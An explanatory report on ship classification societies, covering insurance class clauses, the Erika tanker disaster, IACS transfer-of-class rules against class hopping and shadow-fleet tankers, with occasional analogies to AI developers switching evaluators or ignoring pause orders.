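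The cargo clause puts less pressure on the shipowner, because the policyholder is usually somebody else. Cargo on an unclassed ship can stay insured, but the cargo owner has to notify the underwriters promptly and agree a new price. If the cargo is lost before they agree, the underwriters may still pay, provided that cover would have been available on reasonable commercial terms. Cargo owners also pay extra under the clause for older ships, generally bulk carriers over 10 years old and other ships over 15, even if the ships are in class. These terms affect the shipowner only if cargo owners avoid ships whose cargo is expensive to insure.

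### Whether insurers keep the societies strict

Insurers have occasionally responded to problems at a society. When IACS suspended the Polish Register of Shipping from full membership, London's cargo underwriters replaced their standard classification clause to reflect the change, according to the Joint Cargo Committee's *Institute Classification Clause*. But the underwriters were following IACS's decision and had not judged the Polish society themselves.

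P&I clubs have a good reason to be selective about classification societies, because their members pay for each other's losses. The Swedish Club's *Member's obligations with regard to classification and requirements by Classification Society* warns that the societies with the strictest requirements "may not attract the most registrations". The club therefore insists on approving each ship's society. Gard tracks societies' performance for a similar reason and normally accepts only IACS members.

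A commercial hull insurer can make money from a badly maintained ship if the premium is high enough. Suppose a ship classed by a strict society costs its insurer an average of $200,000 a year in claims, and a similar ship classed by a lax society costs $280,000. An insurer that can charge $300,000 for the second ship has no financial reason to turn it away. In a soft market, where insurers compete hard and premiums fall, it might accept less than $280,000 and hope for below-average claims that year.

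London's insurance market was soft in the late 1980s. Nunn writes that underwriters had spent four years raising hull premiums, and that competition wiped out almost all of the improvement in less than a year. Shipowners were short of money, and insurance was one of the few large costs they could cut. Nunn had chaired the London market's hull committee and sat on the board of Lloyd's Register, so he had little reason to exaggerate the market's failings. He acknowledges that people in shipping blamed underwriters as well as classification societies for substandard ships.

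Owners also resisted the stricter hull clauses of 1995. Allen (1995) reports in *The Institute Time Clauses-Hulls 1/11/95* that the International Chamber of Shipping and two other owners' groups threatened the London market over them. The clauses took effect anyway, but underwriters can waive the rules on class in writing, and an owner with a large fleet is well placed to negotiate a waiver.

Insurers are better at enforcing a classification society's decision than at making societies strict. When a society suspends a ship's class, most cover ends automatically, so no insurer has to risk losing a client by choosing to end it. But an insurer that turns away an owner for using a lax society may lose the business to a competitor. Some sanctioned tankers sail with other insurers altogether.

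### Whether AI developers need insurance in the same way

An AI insurance policy could copy the London hull clause. Cover would end if the developer ignored the evaluator's order to pause or changed evaluator without the insurer's consent. But this would influence only developers that needed the cover.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that the largest developers could manage without insurance. That October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims, because insurers were reluctant to cover them fully. Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. A developer that would lose $3 billion by pausing is unlikely to pause just to keep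 $300 million of cover, unless its customers or investors insist on insurance.

Insurers were also trying to limit their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

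Under a class clause, a hull insurer covers a ship as long as it stays in class, so the owner has a reason to satisfy the surveyor. These exclusions give AI developers no similar incentive, because passing an evaluation gains a developer nothing from an insurer that excludes AI whatever the results.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Marine insurers rarely have this problem, because ships usually sink in separate accidents.

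Some insurers connect AI cover to testing. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer insurance, developed by the company Armilla, against losses from chatbot errors. Armilla assesses a model beforehand, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs worse than it did then. Such policies are mainly for businesses that use AI. If those businesses refused to buy models they could not insure, developers would have a commercial reason to satisfy an evaluator before release. The businesses would have much less influence over a training run for a model that was not yet on sale.

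Shipowners depend on insurance partly because lenders, charterers and governments require it. Lenders could demand something similar from AI developers that borrow to build data centres, and one proposal from 2026 would make insurance compulsory. An insurer could then put real pressure on a developer that ignored a pause, provided the developer could not buy the same cover from a less demanding insurer.

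## The Erika: a tanker that changed society before it broke up

Insurers, charterers and port inspectors rely on class, so a society that keeps an unsound ship in class misleads all of them. On 12 December 1999 the Erika, a Maltese-registered tanker built in 1975, broke in two in a storm off Brittany. Helicopters rescued the 26 crew. The ship was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and about 20,000 tonnes escaped, according to McCarthy's *Legal commentary on issues arising from Captain Botterill's Address*. The oil fouled several hundred kilometres of French coast. Eighteen days before the ship broke up, the Italian society RINA had finished a survey of it and left it in class.

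The most detailed account is the *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* by CPEM, then France's permanent commission of inquiry into accidents at sea. CPEM aimed to prevent similar accidents, not to establish legal liability, and had RINA's complete file on the ship.

### Eight names and four societies

The Erika was the second of eight sister ships from the same Japanese yard. After a brief Japanese registration, it sailed under the flags of Panama, Liberia and Malta, which all accept foreign owners. It had eight names and four managers. Four societies, all members of IACS, classed it in turn.

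| Period | Society | Names of the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NK), Japan | Shinsei Maru, Glory Ocean, Intermar Prosperity |
| 1980–1993 | American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), United States | Intermar Prosperity, South Energy, Jahre Energy, Prime Noble |
| 1993–1998 | Bureau Veritas, France | Prime Noble, Nobless, Erika |
| 1998–1999 | RINA, Italy | Erika |

Three changes of society in 25 years don't prove much, because a new owner or manager may prefer the society it already uses. But the last two each came in a year when the ship had a special survey, which tends to produce the largest repair bills.

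The ship's main weakness developed in the 1990s. To meet pollution rules, tankers had to stop carrying ballast water in their cargo tanks, so the owners gradually turned some of the Erika's cargo tanks into permanent ballast tanks. Without oil to protect it, the steel in these tanks was more exposed to corrosion by seawater. The protective coating almost disappeared in the No. 2 port and No. 2 starboard tanks, which held only seawater from 1993. Heated cargo in the neighbouring tanks worsened the corrosion by causing condensation.

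Bureau Veritas's special survey in 1993 found that corrosion had thinned important parts of the structure by 10% or more. In April 1997 its surveyor judged the No. 2 ballast tanks unacceptable, measured thickness losses of up to 19%, and had the upper parts of several web frames (the ship's transverse ribs) replaced.

### From Bureau Veritas to RINA

The Erika's class certificate from Bureau Veritas was due to expire on 4 June 1998. The ship's manager, the Italian company Panship, suggested a move to RINA. The owner, a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian ones, had no technical experience and took Panship's advice. CPEM could not establish for certain who was behind the Liberian companies.

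RINA began with a pre-entry survey, an inspection that helps a society decide whether to accept a ship. Its surveyor spent two days on board at the Turkish port of Aliaga in February 1998. The crew were handling cargo, so he could not inspect the cargo tanks or the No. 2 starboard ballast tank. He found that the main deck plating had lost between 18% and 68% of its thickness and had holes towards the bow. Some web frames in the ballast tanks had cracked, and the ladders were so corroded that it was hard to get into the tanks. He reported to RINA's head office that the ship was unacceptable without major repairs.

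Panship had planned to move the ship to RINA during a dry-docking in March, but now dropped that plan. The Erika kept trading in Bureau Veritas's class for about four more months. On 20 May, port inspectors at Stavanger in Norway found 11 deficiencies, including hull corrosion, but did not detain the ship.

By then the owners had asked Bureau Veritas for an extension. Bureau Veritas examined the ship at Naples on 2 and 3 June and issued a provisional certificate, valid for a few days, so that the ship could sail empty to a repair yard at Bijela, Montenegro. RINA had meanwhile certified the ship's safety management, which IACS members may do for ships they do not class. The Erika entered dry dock on 19 June and transferred to RINA five days later.

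RINA's special survey lasted until 15 August. A contractor measured the steel's thickness at about 7,000 points. Most of the lengthwise structure had lost around 10% of its thickness, but the deck had lost 14 to 16% on average and up to 26% in places. The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, including 8 or 9% of the deck plating, every other deck stiffener in the No. 2 ballast tanks, and the upper parts of most of the web frames there. RINA then gave the ship its highest class.

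CPEM found a lot wrong with this work:

- The yard had no 16 mm plate, so it replaced some of the original deck plating with 14 mm and even 12 mm steel. Panship and the yard apparently justified the 14 mm plates by a 25% tolerance on thickness. By that measure, a new 12 mm plate was at the limit on the day the yard welded it in.
- Nobody checked the welds with X-rays or ultrasound, even in sensitive areas. The yard only tested whether they leaked.
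- RINA's surveyor was not always present during the repairs, and the yard cut openings in the ballast tanks without RINA's prior approval.
- A special survey takes almost a year to prepare properly, and there had been no time for that.
- The surveyor sent the thickness measurements to RINA's head office for technical analysis only in September, when the ship was already back at work.

CPEM also thought that 7,000 measurements were too few for a ship of this size. But the Erika passed on the figures RINA had. CPEM later calculated the ship's section modulus, a measure of how well a hull resists bending. At deck level, the modulus was above the IACS minimum for existing ships, by 5.5% amidships and 3.4% at the No. 2 tanks.

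### Eighteen days

RINA split the 1999 annual survey in two. At Genoa in August, its surveyor examined the engine and the system that keeps explosive gas out of the cargo tanks. The hull survey was due by 15 November, but the surveyor did not inspect the ballast tanks until the ship reached Augusta in Sicily on 22 November. The Erika kept its class, but under the IACS procedure that applied from 2020, a week's delay would have suspended it automatically.

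At Augusta, the surveyor confirmed that the coating in the ballast tanks was poor and saw that deck stiffeners in the No. 2 tanks had thinned. He did not have them measured there, but asked for measurements and any necessary repairs by the end of January 2000. These were conditions of class, so the ship could keep trading until then. According to The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions*, RINA also restored the ship's full deadweight of 37,283 tonnes, which had been reduced earlier that month at the owner's request to meet a port's limits. This let the ship load fully before anyone had resolved the surveyor's doubts about the structure under the deck.

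The owner apparently meant to have the measurements done at the next port, Cartagena. A contractor came on board but lacked the right equipment, and nobody came at Corunna or Dunkirk. CPEM found it worrying that the surveyor had asked for so much, since an annual survey would not normally lead to such requests. A surveyor who was worried enough to go beyond routine could have had the measurements taken before the ship left Augusta. This would have delayed the ship and cost the owner money, and the rules left the choice to the surveyor and his society.

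On 11 December, the ship began to lean to starboard in the Bay of Biscay. Oil from a cargo tank had leaked through the bulkhead into the No. 2 starboard ballast tank, and the crew found cracks up to 2.4 metres long in the deck above. The master sent a distress call, cancelled it after reducing the list, and headed for the French port of Donges. Early the next morning the side of the ballast tank tore away, and two hours later the hull broke.

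CPEM concluded that the bulkhead failed first, then the web frames, then the side plating. The ship had met a standard for overall strength, and CPEM calculated that the hull as a whole could have survived the storm if all its parts had still been properly connected. But the ship was lost because of corrosion in one tank. With the ballast tank and the cargo tank both open to the sea, the load on the hull was more than 60% above the permitted maximum.

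### Whether the owner was class hopping

Critics at the time more or less considered the Erika a case of class hopping. *Others sink in Erika's wake*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, cited the ship's four classification societies as evidence that it was too easy to "class-hop". Strictly, though, whether the Erika was a case of class hopping depends on the owner's motive for changing societies.

Some of the evidence suggests that the owner wanted to avoid repairs. The owner changed society just as a special survey fell due, a year after Bureau Veritas had found two tanks unacceptable. Since its founding, Panship had been RINA's client for safety-management certification. CPEM also believed that the owner chose suppliers, particularly the repair yard, for purely economic reasons.

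But RINA initially refused, and its February report was at least as damning as anything Bureau Veritas had written, which would hardly have encouraged an owner looking for a lenient society. The owner eventually paid for repairs from a list that drew on both RINA's survey and Bureau Veritas's recommendations, and RINA carried out the special survey. CPEM attributes the choice of society to Panship's advice, not to a wish to avoid repairs.

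We don't know what Bureau Veritas would have demanded if the Erika had stayed, but its sister ships offer a rough comparison. One of them, the Fenerbahce, needed 185 tonnes of new steel in 1995 and another 650 tonnes in 2000, compared with 100 tonnes for the Erika. The Erika may have been treated leniently, but the ships were not necessarily in the same condition, and Bureau Veritas might also have accepted 100 tonnes.

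Class hopping is therefore unproven. Whatever the owner's motive, the ship went through a special survey and repairs, and it still sank.

### RINA's defence and the 22 ships

In February 2000 RINA said it had acted correctly, as reported in MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom* (2000). Its chief executive said all the sister ships had suffered structural problems, three of them serious, and that "no information on this history of problems was available". RINA recommended that societies exchange all their information when a ship changes class.

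RINA's technical report, prepared with British and Italian experts, followed in April, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Erika*. MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss* says the report blamed a crack low in the hull that people had misjudged and mishandled for 18 hours. CPEM agreed that the hull had failed progressively, but did not agree that better handling would have saved the ship. It criticised the master for not following his emergency plan, yet concluded that nothing could have prevented the disaster, given the state of the ship. Malta's inquiry, which McCarthy summarises, listed the quality of RINA's survey among the causes, along with corrosion, repairs, design and the sea.

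RINA's complaint about the missing history is fair, but it is a weak defence because RINA's own surveyor had found cracked frames and holes in the deck four months before RINA accepted the ship.

RINA also reviewed its other ships. In the first three months of 2000 it withdrew class from 22 of them, totalling 394,100 gross tons, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). They included six oil tankers and two bulk carriers over 25 years old. A spokesman said the owners were unwilling or unable to reach high enough standards.

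Ships rarely become unfit for class in three months, so RINA had probably been certifying many of these ships when they already fell below the standard it now applied. It may also have raised that standard, and without figures for an ordinary quarter it is hard to say how unusual 22 withdrawals were. But the timing suggests that RINA could have acted earlier. Withdrawing class meant losing a client, but after the Erika sank, keeping a bad ship threatened RINA's reputation, and lawsuits followed.

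### What did not move with the ship

IACS members already had a transfer agreement in 1998. As CPEM's *Rapport d'enquête sur le naufrage de l'Erika* explains, the gaining society had to take over all the losing society's requirements and report back to it. These requirements included unfinished repairs, but a list of repairs does not show how a ship has aged. The worst losses surveyors reported in the No. 2 ballast tanks rose from 19% in 1997 to about 26% in 1998, even though Bureau Veritas had ordered repairs in between. CPEM recommended that the losing society hand over its complete file, and IACS later tightened its transfer rules.

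The agreement also gave RINA no obvious reason to warn Bureau Veritas in February 1998, when the ship had not yet changed society. One society could therefore find a ship unacceptable while another kept it in class.

Knowledge of the sister ships was even more scattered. Seven IACS societies classed the eight ships over the years, and CPEM found that the societies exchanged no information about the ships. NK had classed six of the eight, but the Erika left NK in 1980, before the structural failures that CPEM lists. Bureau Veritas had classed two of the others. RINA had classed only the Erika, according to CPEM's list.

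Oil companies had the ship inspected seven times in its last year, but none of their inspectors examined the structure of the ballast tanks. BP Amoco and Exxon refused approval in November after finding deficiencies, including in the navigation equipment, but Total, which chartered the ship for its last voyage, made its own decisions. After the Stavanger inspection, Norway had asked for the ship to be given priority for another check. Inspectors in Sardinia did that check in May 1999 but looked only at certificates, and this cancelled the priority. The master knew that the No. 2 tanks were heavily corroded, but he was reassured because an IACS member had given the ship its highest class.

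In August 1999, RINA audited Panship at Malta's request, found serious failings and recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety-management certificate. Malta did not act. CPEM thought a suspension might have changed what followed. RINA could not suspend that certificate itself, but it did control the Erika's class, and it still waited until November to inspect the ballast tanks.

By December, every body that had to approve the ship had done so, often relying on another's approval. An AI developer that switched evaluators could benefit from the same gaps. If the new evaluator received only a list of unfinished fixes, it would not know which dangerous capabilities had kept returning after earlier fixes, or how similar models had failed elsewhere. A mutual auditor would have that history for every signatory's models, but only while the developers stayed with it.

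## The rules against escaping repairs by changing society

IACS's agreement against class hopping was in place before the Erika sank. CPEM found that the Transfer of Class Agreement (TOCA) covered the ship's move to RINA in June 1998, and the European Commission noted in March 2000 that IACS members had "adopted and implemented" it. The agreement can look newer because its current version, a procedure numbered PR1A, applies only to transfers that owners requested on or after 1 July 2009, almost ten years after the sinking. But PR1A itself refers to records from transfers made since 1 July 2001.

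The main rule in 2000 was much the same as it is now. The gaining society could issue certificates only after the owner had properly dealt with every overdue survey, condition of class and operating restriction from the losing society, according to *Maritime safety* (2000), the European Parliament's summary of the Commission's proposal. But the gaining society had no right to the ship's full history, and sometimes it apparently lacked basic documents too. In November 1999, 17 months after the Erika's transfer, an inspection for Exxon found that some of the plans that IACS's transfer procedure required were missing, according to the French text of the inquiry's report on Vie-publique.fr.

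### Three societies lose patience

IACS announced a special meeting to review its procedures within weeks of the sinking, as Marine Link's *Inspection Groups Mull Changes* (2000) reported. Its council met in Hamburg on 16 February 2000, according to a chronology by IACS (2022). By December, three of IACS's ten members, Lloyd's Register, ABS and the Norwegian society Det Norske Veritas (DNV), had decided that it was moving too slowly. The three published a ten-point plan on 15 March 2001. David Moorhouse, the chief executive of Lloyd's Register, compared working through IACS's committees to "pushing treacle up a hill", according to Marine Link's *ABS, DNV, LR Take Action* (2001).

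Moorhouse gave an example of what they were trying to stop. Lloyd's Register had recently surveyed a 25-year-old ship and found that it needed four major repairs. Within an hour of hearing this, the owner gave notice that the ship would transfer to another society. Moorhouse implied that the other society was more lenient, but he was losing the customer, and he didn't say what the other society went on to require. Still, an hour is very little time to choose a new society, so the owner had probably considered leaving before the survey.

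Marine Link's *Leading Societies Launch Sweeping Safety Initiatives* (2001) lists the ten points. Several of them dealt with problems that the Erika had exposed:

- Two surveyors would attend every special survey of a tanker or bulk carrier over 15 years old.
- The societies would warn each other about defects in sister ships.
- Over time, they would end the practice of one society classing a ship while another certified its safety management.
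- The losing society would deal with conditions of class and other outstanding items before a transfer was complete.

A society that adopted these rules alone would risk losing its worst customers, and their fees, to competitors. The three reduced this risk by acting together, but owners could still go to the other seven. Moorhouse admitted that "we may even lose some business". Lloyd's Register could afford the loss because its reserves of £304 million were almost as large as its latest annual turnover of £323 million. The three invited the other members to join but did not wait for them.

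IACS's revised agreement took effect on 1 July 2001, less than four months later. IACS members now had to give the gaining society access to a ship's full class history, including the results of steel thickness measurements, according to Gulf News' *IACS enforces revision of transfer of class agreement*. The gaining society could send somebody to read the files or ask for copies. Older ships also faced more thorough surveys on entry. It is hard to say how much the three societies contributed to these changes, because the European Commission was also pressing for reform.

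In March 2000 the Commission proposed making the agreement's main provisions compulsory for every classification society recognised by the EU, including those outside IACS. The EU adopted rules on transfers, and the current ones are in Regulation 391/2009, which IACS's procedure cites for two of its steps. The agreement began as a promise among competitors and now has some legal force.

### PR1A step by step

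The steps below come from IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), which took effect in January 2022. IACS has made three small revisions since then, the last two of which took effect on 1 January 2026. Together, the three revisions eased the inspection of certain tankers' cargo tanks, required more plans for passenger ships and clarified which societies the procedure covers.

1. The owner asks the gaining society in writing to class the ship, and authorises it to get the ship's current status from the losing society.
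2. The gaining society notifies the losing society within two working days.
3. The losing society replies within two working days with a full list of overdue surveys and of conditions of class, including their due dates.
4. The owner carries out the overdue repairs and presents the ship for any overdue surveys. The gaining society surveys and signs off this work if the ship is under 15 years old. For older ships, the losing society does so.
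5. The gaining society carries out its own entry survey, even if the ship's records are up to date.
6. The gaining society gives the flag state three working days to issue any further instructions.
7. The gaining society issues an interim certificate of class, which allows the ship to trade.
8. Within a month of receiving the request in step 2, the losing society makes all its class survey records available, including thickness measurements from the last special survey onwards. The gaining society must review these records before it finally accepts the ship.
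9. The gaining society reports back. Within a month of issuing the interim certificate, it tells the losing society when, where and how the owner dealt with each overdue item.

The entry survey is more demanding for older ships. The table leaves out exceptions for some tankers and gas carriers, where surveyors can examine the cargo tanks from the outside.

| Age of ship | Who signs off overdue items | Minimum hull survey on entry |
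|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Gaining society | Annual survey |
| 5 to 9 years | Gaining society | Annual survey and a sample of ballast spaces |
| 10 to 14 years | Gaining society | Annual survey and a sample of ballast and cargo spaces |
| 15 to 19 years | Losing society | As above, but most tankers and bulk carriers need an intermediate or special survey, whichever is due next |
| 20 years and over | Losing society | Special survey |

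The procedure also covers an owner who lets the ship's class lapse and then applies elsewhere. Both societies' duties continue while class is suspended and for six months after it is withdrawn. If a repair costs $500,000 and the ship normally earns $10,000 a day after running costs, laying it up for six months to escape the procedure would cost the owner about $1.8 million.

### A 20-year-old ship with an overdue repair

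In an invented example, a 20-year-old bulk carrier's society has imposed two conditions of class. The owner had to replace corroded frames in a ballast tank by 15 May and must renew some worn deck plating by 30 September. The frames are still corroded on Monday 1 June, when the owner asks another society to take the ship.

The gaining society has until Wednesday 3 June to notify the losing society. If it does so that day, the losing society must send its list by Friday 5 June. The list shows the frames as overdue and the deck plating as outstanding, meaning the work still has to be done but isn't due yet.

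Because the ship is over 15 years old, the losing society, which the owner is trying to leave, has to sign off the frames. The owner has a yard replace them, and the losing society's surveyor approves the work on 19 June. By 3 July, the gaining society can also see the ship's survey records.

The ship then needs a special survey, which the gaining society completes on Friday 10 July. It may use the losing society's thickness measurements if they are recent enough, but it must take some of its own to check them. It contacts the flag state the same day, hears no objection, and issues the interim certificate on Thursday 16 July. By then the owner has spent more than six weeks on the transfer and has still had to pay for the repair.

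For the deck plating, by contrast, the interim certificate or a record kept with it must list the repair and its deadline, and the certificate stays valid only if the owner completes the work by 30 September "as specified by the losing Society". But the gaining society's surveyor now decides whether the owner has met that specification. If the losing society specified 40 tonnes of new steel in writing, the surveyor has little room for leniency. If it only asked the owner to renew "wasted plating as necessary", a more lenient surveyor could accept 20 tonnes.

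### What an owner can still gain by moving

PR1A counts an item as overdue only if its date has passed when the losing society receives the gaining society's request. If the bulk carrier's owner had applied in late April, the frames would have been outstanding but not overdue, and the losing society would have had no right to sign them off. An owner who expects trouble therefore has a reason to change society before the due date.

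The owner in Moorhouse's example left about as early as possible. Unless Lloyd's Register had demanded the four repairs before the ship sailed, their deadlines were probably still some way off, so they would not count as overdue under PR1A either. The gaining society would have to do a special survey of a ship that old, and it would inherit the four repairs with their deadlines, but Lloyd's Register would not judge the finished work. The 2001 plan, as Marine Link described it, would have given the losing society that power over outstanding items too.

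There is a case for the weaker rule. If the losing society could hold up a transfer over every outstanding item, it could punish departing customers by imposing new conditions or being slow to send a surveyor. Owners with good reasons to move would also have to carry out repairs months before they were due. PR1A limits the losing society's veto to older ships and missed deadlines, where the risk of a dangerous ship is higher and the owner has less excuse. A transfer rule for AI evaluators would have to strike a similar balance.

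If the losing society doesn't send a list within three working days of being asked, the gaining society may use the status information that the owner provides. It must still meet the other requirements and remind the owner in writing that the usual conditions apply. An owner could exploit this by handing over an old status report that leaves out a recent condition of class. If the losing society reports an overdue item after the interim certificate has been issued, the owner must deal with it at the next port. Otherwise the gaining society must withdraw the certificate at once, unless the ship sails directly to a place where the work can be done. Until the losing society reports the item, the ship could sail with a defect that only that society and the owner know about.

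The order of the steps leaves another gap, because a young ship with nothing overdue could be trading under an interim certificate before anyone at the gaining society has read its survey records. The records may take a month to arrive, and the ship may need only a short annual survey. The gap matters less for ships of 20 years or more, because they need a special survey, which takes longer and should reveal much of what is in the records.

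PR1A also can't transfer information that the losing society never had. In the early 1990s London's hull underwriters began to demand independent structural surveys of some ships before insuring them. Of about 100 ships surveyed, only 18 fully complied with class rules, according to the Parliament of Australia (1992). Underwriters probably chose ships that worried them, so the proportion is weak evidence about the world fleet. But if those ships had changed society, many of their defects might not have been on any list. The only part of the procedure that protects against this is a thorough entry survey, which the gaining society carries out for a customer it wants to win.

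Societies compete openly for these customers. ABS and Lloyd's Register were among the societies that campaigned against class hopping in 2001, and both now advertise how easy it is to join them. ABS's *Transfer of Class FAQs* call moving from another IACS member "a straightforward matter" and say that ABS charges only for surveys it credits towards classification. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* promises to make the process "as straightforward and seamless as possible". Most owners who read these pages presumably have no repairs to hide, and a society can process the paperwork quickly while still being strict about the condition of a ship's steel.

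In the South China Morning Post's *Classification societies under fire over competition and responsibilities*, Paul Slater, a spokesman for the tanker owners' association Intertanko, proposed that IACS have one set of standards worldwide, so that owners could not change society to get "less vigorous inspections". He also questioned whether societies should compete for business abroad at all. Common standards would do more about differences in the written rules than about differences between surveyors.

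### Whether class hopping has declined

There is very little evidence that the transfer rules reduced class hopping. No one seems to have published a comparison of transfers before and after July 2001, or of how often ships that changed society were later detained or lost.

The most relevant study, Cariou and Wolff's *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (2011), used six years of port inspection data on 7,500 ships to model jointly whether a ship changed flag and whether it changed society. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to do both, as were ships that had changed flag and society before.

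This is consistent with owners still escaping repairs, but there are other explanations. Worn ships are often sold, and a buyer may prefer a different society. A strict society may also push a bad ship out, as RINA did with 22 ships in early 2000. Cariou and Wolff were interested in another motive, avoiding inspections. Port officials consider a ship's society when they choose which ships to inspect, so an owner who wants fewer inspections has a reason to join a society with a good reputation rather than a lenient one. The study does not test the transfer rules, so it can't show whether class hopping would have been more common without them.

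IACS said in 2001 that most ships changing society were not substandard, according to Gulf News. This is plausible, but the rules were written for the minority that were. IACS's statement would still be true if the owners of one transferring ship in ten were escaping repairs.

IACS probably has the data for a better test. Under PR1A, the losing society must report every completed transfer to a shared database, along with the ship's overdue surveys and conditions of class. IACS also publishes a list of ships leaving class, with the reasons for suspension. It expected to add around 2,000 ships a year to the list, according to The Motorship's *IACS highlights leavers*. A researcher could match ships that changed society with ships of the same age and type that stayed, and compare how often port officials detained each group over the next two years.

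A simple count of transfers would be misleading, because class hopping can appear to surge when ships change society for reasons unrelated to repairs. In one spring, most of the tankers operated by the Russian company Sovcomflot moved to the Indian Register of Shipping after sanctions led DNV, Lloyd's Register and ABS to drop them. TradeWinds traced the transfers using data on IACS's website.

### Which societies have to follow the procedure

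PR1A applies only to societies that submit to IACS's Quality System Certification Scheme, under which auditors check whether a society follows IACS's procedures. IACS agreed on the scheme in 1991 and at first used its own auditors. In 2009, as part of a settlement with the European Commission, it handed the audits to independent certification bodies and removed its council from the process. It also opened the scheme to societies that are not IACS members and don't want to join. The outside auditors make the transfer rules more credible, because IACS no longer decides whether its own members have complied.

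If a losing society believes that the gaining society broke the rules, it must first raise the matter with that society. If they can't agree, IACS's complaints procedure applies. The association has occasionally expelled a society. In June 2000 the Polish Register of Shipping lost its associate status after an investigation into the loss of the ship Leader L, in which 18 people died. That case did not involve a breach of the transfer rules. The Polish register became a full member again in 2011.

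Polski Rejestr Statków's *Publication 97/P* (2022) makes PR1A mandatory and applies it to societies under the quality scheme and to those recognised by the EU. Flag states can adopt it too. According to the Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025), Liberia, one of the largest ship registries, announced in September 2025 that it would apply PR1A, with some exceptions, to ships that change society while on its register or while joining it.

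The scheme affects ships that enter it differently from ships that leave it. A separate procedure, PR1D, covers ships that enter from an outside society. It also covers ships whose society is in the scheme but which do not themselves meet all the relevant IACS rules, which can happen when the society has only recently joined. The gaining society is inside the scheme, so auditors can check how it treated the ship.

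No similar rules apply when a ship moves the other way, to an outside society that the EU does not recognise. PR1A does not require that society to ask what repairs are overdue, wait for them, or survey the ship before issuing a certificate. The losing society can withdraw class, notify the flag state and publish the fact, but it can't make the outside society read its list. If the bulk carrier's owner could find a flag state, an insurer and customers willing to accept the new certificate, the ship could keep trading with its corroded frames.

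## Tankers that keep sailing after losing their class

Many oil tankers already trade without class from an IACS member. They belong to the shadow fleet, the mostly old tankers that carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, usually without mainstream insurance and often under opaque ownership. The leading classification societies have withdrawn class from many of these ships, but this hasn't stopped the trade.

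### Withdrawals over sanctions, not steel

The withdrawals began after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 11 March, IACS removed Russia's society, the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a step that required the agreement of at least 75% of the members. The official statement, reproduced in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022), attributes the decision to sanctions, particularly in the UK, where IACS is based, and to advice from outside lawyers. It doesn't criticise the register's surveys.

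Three days later, ABS (2022) withdrew its class services from all Russian ships and companies, also because of sanctions. Lloyd's Register, DNV and Bureau Veritas stopped working for Russian companies too.

Some observers expected the expulsion to do serious damage. Lloyd's List thought Russian-controlled ships would find it harder to keep their insurance. The Lieber Institute's *War Sanctions Steadily Degrade the Russian Maritime Sector* argued that Russian ships could no longer replace the foreign container lines that had left Russia's domestic routes.

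The Russian register told its clients that nothing had changed. *Information (instruction) for shipowners following the IACS Council decision* (2022) pointed out that a society gets its authority to issue statutory certificates from flag states, not from IACS. Sixty-eight flag states recognized the register, and the shipping conventions give IACS members no special privileges. This was a good answer for flag states but not for insurers, since P&I clubs such as Gard normally require ships to be classed by an IACS member.

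### To India, then to Russia

At first, Sovcomflot, Russia's state-owned shipping company, didn't have to leave IACS. Around 70 of its tankers moved to the Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass), an IACS member, according to TradeWinds. By June 2022 IRClass had certified more than 80 ships managed by a Dubai company that Sovcomflot's website listed as a subsidiary, according to Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Get Their Safety Certification From India via Dubai Company* (2022). IRClass said it had not classed any ships owned, flagged or managed by Russian companies, which could only be true if the Dubai subsidiary didn't count as Russian.

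IACS said it did not discuss its members' commercial activities. Its transfer rules covered these moves, so the requirement to complete overdue repairs should have still applied when the ships moved to IRClass. But those rules deal with a ship's condition, and they did not prevent one member from taking ships that others had dropped over sanctions.

The next large fleet to lose class belonged to Gatik Ship Management, a Mumbai company that managed more than 40 tankers and had quickly become a major carrier of Russian oil. In the spring of 2023, many of its tankers lost their insurer, flag and classification society within about two months. The dates below come from Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Register Drops Ships of Top Indian Carrier of Russian Oil* (2023) and Reuters' *Top Shipper of Russian Oil Secures Indian Cover as Western Certifiers Exit* (2023).

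- **Insurer:** By early April the American Club, a large P&I insurer, no longer covered Gatik's ships. Cover from the Russian insurer Ingosstrakh for one tanker, the Prometheus, expired that month, and Ingosstrakh did not renew it.
- **Flag:** In April the registry of St. Kitts and Nevis said it was removing its flag from 36 of the ships. By late May Gatik had 15 ships under Gabon's flag, up from nine at the start of April, and had moved at least four to Mongolia's.
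- **Class:** Lloyd's Register said it would withdraw class from 21 ships by 3 June, a figure that Reuters later gave as 22. ABS was dropping 13. But about three dozen Gatik ships had already obtained certification from IRClass since mid-March.

Lloyd's Register said it withdrew class from ships that the authorities had found to be breaching sanctions, where the evidence supported this. Eleven of its 21 ships also held certificates from IRClass. IACS requires a second society to follow the first in withdrawing class only when the reasons are technical, so a withdrawal over sanctions did not oblige IRClass to act.

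IRClass acted differently when sanctions reached ships in its own class. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned 14 tankers that IRClass had certified. By May IRClass had dropped 12 of them, and all 12 had moved to the Russian register (Verma, Saul and Stolyarov, 2024, *Russian Certifier Steps in After India Drops Safety Cover*). Most of the 12 were then anchored in Russian ports or sailing to them.

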